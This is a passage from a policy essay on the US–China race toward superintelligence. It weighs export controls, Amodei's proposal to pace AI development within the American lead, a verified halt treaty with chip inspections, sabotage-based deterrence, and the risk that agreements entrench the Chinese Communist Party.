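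The value of *a* also depends on how bad loss of control would be. Suppose someone gives democratic control 100 points and authoritarian control 30. If loss of control gets 0 points, *a* is 0.3. If it gets 40, because the AI might have decent values, *a* is about −0.17, since authoritarian control is 10 points below loss of control and democratic control is 60 points above it. Davidson's argument that a human dictator could be worse than an AI is therefore a reason to race against a dictator, but also to worry about who would control an American superintelligence.

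### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that a democracy that wins will stay democratic. If there were a 20 percent chance that its victory also ended in authoritarian control worth *a*, racing would be better only if *a* were below about 0.26, down from 0.31. The change is modest because the democracy could turn authoritarian whether it raced or not. It would be larger if racing made an authoritarian turn more likely, for example because the president claimed emergency powers or put a single secret project in charge of the best AI.

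War could change the answer more. A rival that expected to lose the race for good might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. If racing added a 10 percent chance of a war as bad as losing control, racing would be better only if *a* were below about 0.09. This assumption is pessimistic, since people could recover from most wars. Going slower could also lead to war if it made China confident enough to invade Taiwan.

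If the democracy delays, people could also die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Ord argues that delay matters very little to humanity's long-run future. The universe's expansion carries galaxies beyond reach, but this reduces what humanity could eventually achieve by only about one part in five billion a year. Someone with cancer, or anyone who cares mostly about people alive today, could still reasonably accept more risk to get the technology sooner. But a few years' delay would have to lead to a great many deaths to outweigh even a small reduction in the risk of killing everyone.

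The most important omission is an agreement by both sides to slow down together. This might keep the democracy's chance of winning at 90 percent while reducing the risk of losing control to 10 percent. That would be worth 0.81 + 0.09*a*, which is better than racing unless authoritarian control is far worse than extinction. The rival might cheat. Suppose cheating would leave the democracy where it would have been if it had slowed down alone. Even if authoritarian control were as bad as losing control (*a* = 0), the agreement would be better than racing as long as it had more than a one-in-three chance of holding. But the democracy could end up worse off than that if it noticed the cheating too late, and 80,000 Hours warns that a would-be dictator could take over a stronger international body set up to catch cheats.

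## What follows for AI policy

American policy on China and AI relies mainly on export controls. The best-known proposals to supplement or replace them are to slow AI development without giving up the American lead, to negotiate a limit that both countries can verify, and to deter a race by threatening sabotage. Which of these makes sense depends on how much one fears the CCP's ambitions and losing control of AI.

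### Keeping a lead through export controls

Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States could extend its lead over China from several months to between one and two years, mainly by further limiting Chinese computing power. Chinese laboratories still get restricted American chips by smuggling them or renting time on them abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic wants the government to close both routes, tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment and punish distillation.

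The government has done some of this. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China may buy with a licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few. Amodei also supports three bills, listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

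Supporters of export controls have to believe that a Chinese superintelligence would be considerably worse than an American one. The risk that it would help China conquer Taiwan might be reason enough, even if China wouldn't try to rule the world. Supporters also need some confidence that American companies can control what they build. Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip safety precautions, so a longer lead would give Americans time to be careful. But export controls don't make companies use the time that way. A company far ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, and so still be tempted to skip precautions.

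Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, but Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to. Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and has made little progress in the hardest parts of chipmaking despite its spending. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also mentions an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own.

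This reply is convincing for the next few years but less so for the next 15. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2040 will be too late to matter. If superintelligence takes much longer, export controls may have helped create a supply of chips that nobody outside China can limit or count.

### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei argues in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the CCP. If they slow down more, China could overtake them. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Gonzalez (2026) reported that week, in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, that Bessent had gone further and warned that "nothing else would matter"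 if China won.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the American lead is six months, meaning that China would need six months at its present speed to reach today's American level. The next table shows how long China would take to catch up if American companies slowed down. The last column assumes that China would also slow down, because its laboratories would have less American work to copy, but only by half as much.

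| American speed | China keeps its present speed | China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 12 months |

If China keeps its speed, the United States gains six months however quickly it uses up its lead. At half speed, for example, it takes 12 months to make six months' progress. If China slows by half as much as the United States does, the gain is 12 months. The size of the budget therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation and other copying, which nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows. The lead is also uncertain, with estimates from about three months to nine. A government that followed the rule would probably discover that it had used up its lead only when a Chinese company released a better model.

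To put the rule into practice, Amodei proposes that each leading company let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has already begun working with the evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements. After that, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could check compliance. Amodei writes that these steps need not happen strictly in order.

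Part 2, which Amodei published on November 30, adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept to it throughout. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of a model by six weeks while its other research continues, which Lifland estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from a model of AI progress with wide margins of error.

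Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a more basic objection. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

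Even by Amodei's figures, the lead over China looks too short. He wants an extra year or two for safety work, but a six-month lead allows only six months unless China slows too. This is why he also wants export controls, since a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown.

Parrack offers a more hopeful reply, arguing that the real American advantage is in computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because running experiments side by side helps less than running them one after another. American companies could match China's research with a fraction of their chips, use the rest for safety, security and products, and speed up again if China got too close. If China put half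 its computing power into research and American companies together matched that amount, the American companies would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China would.

Parrack also thinks a slowdown might do little harm. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and careful work might have avoided some of that delay. More time would also let companies guard against spies, who could otherwise wipe out the lead by stealing a finished model.

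He considers several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Some critics oppose any slowdown. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump, who has shown no interest in pacing. People with the opposite worries think the rule is too cautious about China. If the CCP's aims are as limited as Kang and colleagues think, the United States could safely slow down by more than its lead. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about losing control, six extra months would only postpone the disaster. The rule suits people who take both dangers seriously and think a modest amount of extra time would help.

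### A verified agreement with China

An agreement with China would remove the limit that the lead imposes. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They say that the world may need the option to slow down, that no company or country wants to do so alone, and that the tools to do it together do not exist. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

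MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor, and the treaty would also restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build. MIRI accepts that this would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting the industry and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, but it thinks racing to build more powerful AI would be worse.

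Supporters of a treaty to halt superintelligence development must greatly fear losing control of AI, or they would not accept the treaty's drawbacks. They do not have to trust the CCP's intentions, because a halt would deny Xi a superintelligence too. Even someone who expected him to use one for world conquest might welcome the treaty, provided inspectors could catch him cheating.

Checking compliance would begin with the chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory those chips require, so inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and record where each one went. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect.

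Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors its account of the training. The inspectors would then repeat short stretches of it to check whether they got the same copies. They could do this in a data centre that both countries trusted, so that neither learned the other's secrets.

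Random checks would work much better against large projects than small ones. Suppose inspectors examined 1 percent of all chips and could always recognise one that had taken part in a forbidden project. They would almost certainly catch a project with 1,000 chips. One with 100 chips would have a 37 percent chance of escaping (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 16 chips would have an 85 percent chance. If the inspectors drew a new sample every month, the 16-chip project's chance of escaping for a year would fall to about 15 percent. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and the Supermicro case suggests that large numbers can go missing. Better algorithms would also let violators do more with fewer chips.

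Arms control has both good and bad precedents. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let each country inspect the other's bases, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles. But a missile is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verifying AI agreements "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

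Amodei doubts that a halt would last. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said in early December that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined. He prefers national regulation, export controls and limits on distillation. Governments could address his doubt by starting with an agreement modest enough to withstand some cheating, such as a shared waiting period, and tightening it as inspections improved. That would not satisfy MIRI, but it would let governments test inspections before anyone's survival depended on them.

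### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's first reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chip supply and widen the American lead. Beijing has little reason to help manage a race that it expects the United States to win, although Anthropic says that safety talks will go better if the United States is far ahead.

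Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wants to speed up this change by making China "properly scared" of AI.

Eleven days after the commerce ministry's outburst, the two governments agreed to talk. Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and each side published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

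The two lists use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list still calls it AI. A more serious problem is that nobody has said which incidents the channel is for or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel also works only if both sides answer. China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

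Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a general had started the operation.

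According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement between Trump and Xi. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China, in its account, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

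The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. Their next chance to agree on limits is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, though tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can restrain one another without a treaty. It describes a situation it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which no country would try to build AI that could dominate the others because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project.

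The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the project, then use hackers to spoil its training runs without admitting it. If that failed, it could attack the power stations and cooling systems that the data centres need, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. They want governments to make the threats clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

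Deterrence can work even if no one trusts the CCP or knows what it wants. It could also reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, because China might threaten a reckless American project to protect itself. But deterrence works only if rulers would give up a superintelligence to avoid an attack. The more a ruler expects to gain from superintelligence, the larger the threat has to be.

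The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable, a dangerous AI project might look like an ordinary one until it was nearly finished. If the decisive advance were a better algorithm, there might be no special building to attack. Sabotage can also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded his secret nuclear weapons programme.

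Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter a government even if the sabotage might fail. A government may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a data centre if there is a fair chance of losing it. This is plausible while the countries' abilities are close, but the threat could stop working when it mattered most, since the state with the best AI would also have the best defences against hackers. The threat would also probably restrain the United States more than China. American companies announce their plans, publish their research and employ people who talk to journalists, so China would find it easier to identify targets.

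### The closing window

A policy that seeks an overwhelming lead could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He writes that a huge American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing.

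Japan faced such a window in 1941. In July the United States responded to Japan's expansion in Asia by freezing its assets and cutting off its oil. Japan had reserves for at most about two years, and its leaders concluded that if they did not fight soon, they never could. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. China's position is less desperate, because its economy can run without Nvidia's best chips, while Japan's navy could not sail without oil. China also faces an opponent with nuclear weapons.

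Export controls may weaken one of China's reasons not to invade Taiwan, whose factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. The fewer of those chips China can buy, the less it would lose if a war destroyed the factories.

Anthropic expects the opposite effect, calling an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Such an advantage could deter aggression once it existed, but the danger would be greatest earlier, while the lead was growing and China could still act to stop it. Chinese leaders do not now seem to think that superintelligence is about to decide everything, which makes a desperate attack less likely. American officials who say that nothing else would matter if China won are encouraging them to reconsider. So is anyone who tries to scare China about AI, as Smith recommends, although fear of losing control of AI might also lead China to negotiate.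 It would help if the warnings were about AI that nobody could control, and if the United States offered China some assurance about what an American victory would mean.

### Agreements that protect dictators

Beijing would most want the United States to promise not to use AI to end Communist rule. Aschenbrenner would offer something like this. Such a promise might prevent a war, but it could also leave 1.4 billion people under a government that AI had made impossible to remove.

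How much a deal would entrench the CCP depends on its terms. If each side got its own superintelligence and promised to leave the other alone, China's rulers would have everything they needed to replace their police and soldiers. If both sides halted well short of superintelligence, the Party would keep its current surveillance tools, but it would still need people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse. A halt is therefore much less dangerous to Chinese citizens than a deal that gives each side a superintelligence. But a halt would also give governments everywhere close control over large data centres, which is a reason to limit how democratic governments may use that control.

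The West once made a similar bargain with the Soviet Union. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries declared Europe's borders inviolable, which Leonid Brezhnev had wanted for years. Critics accused President Gerald Ford of abandoning Eastern Europe. But the agreement also contained promises about human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to publicise their governments' violations. By the end of 1989, most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen. An agreement with a dictatorship need not make it permanent, though a superintelligence could make dissidents easier to find than they were in the 1970s.

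Negotiators could try to include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or automated policing. Beijing would almost certainly refuse, and inspectors could count chips but would have trouble telling whether a data centre was processing medical scans or private messages. Negotiators would have to choose between an agreement that protected people from losing control of AI and one that also protected Chinese citizens from their government, and only the first seems achievable.
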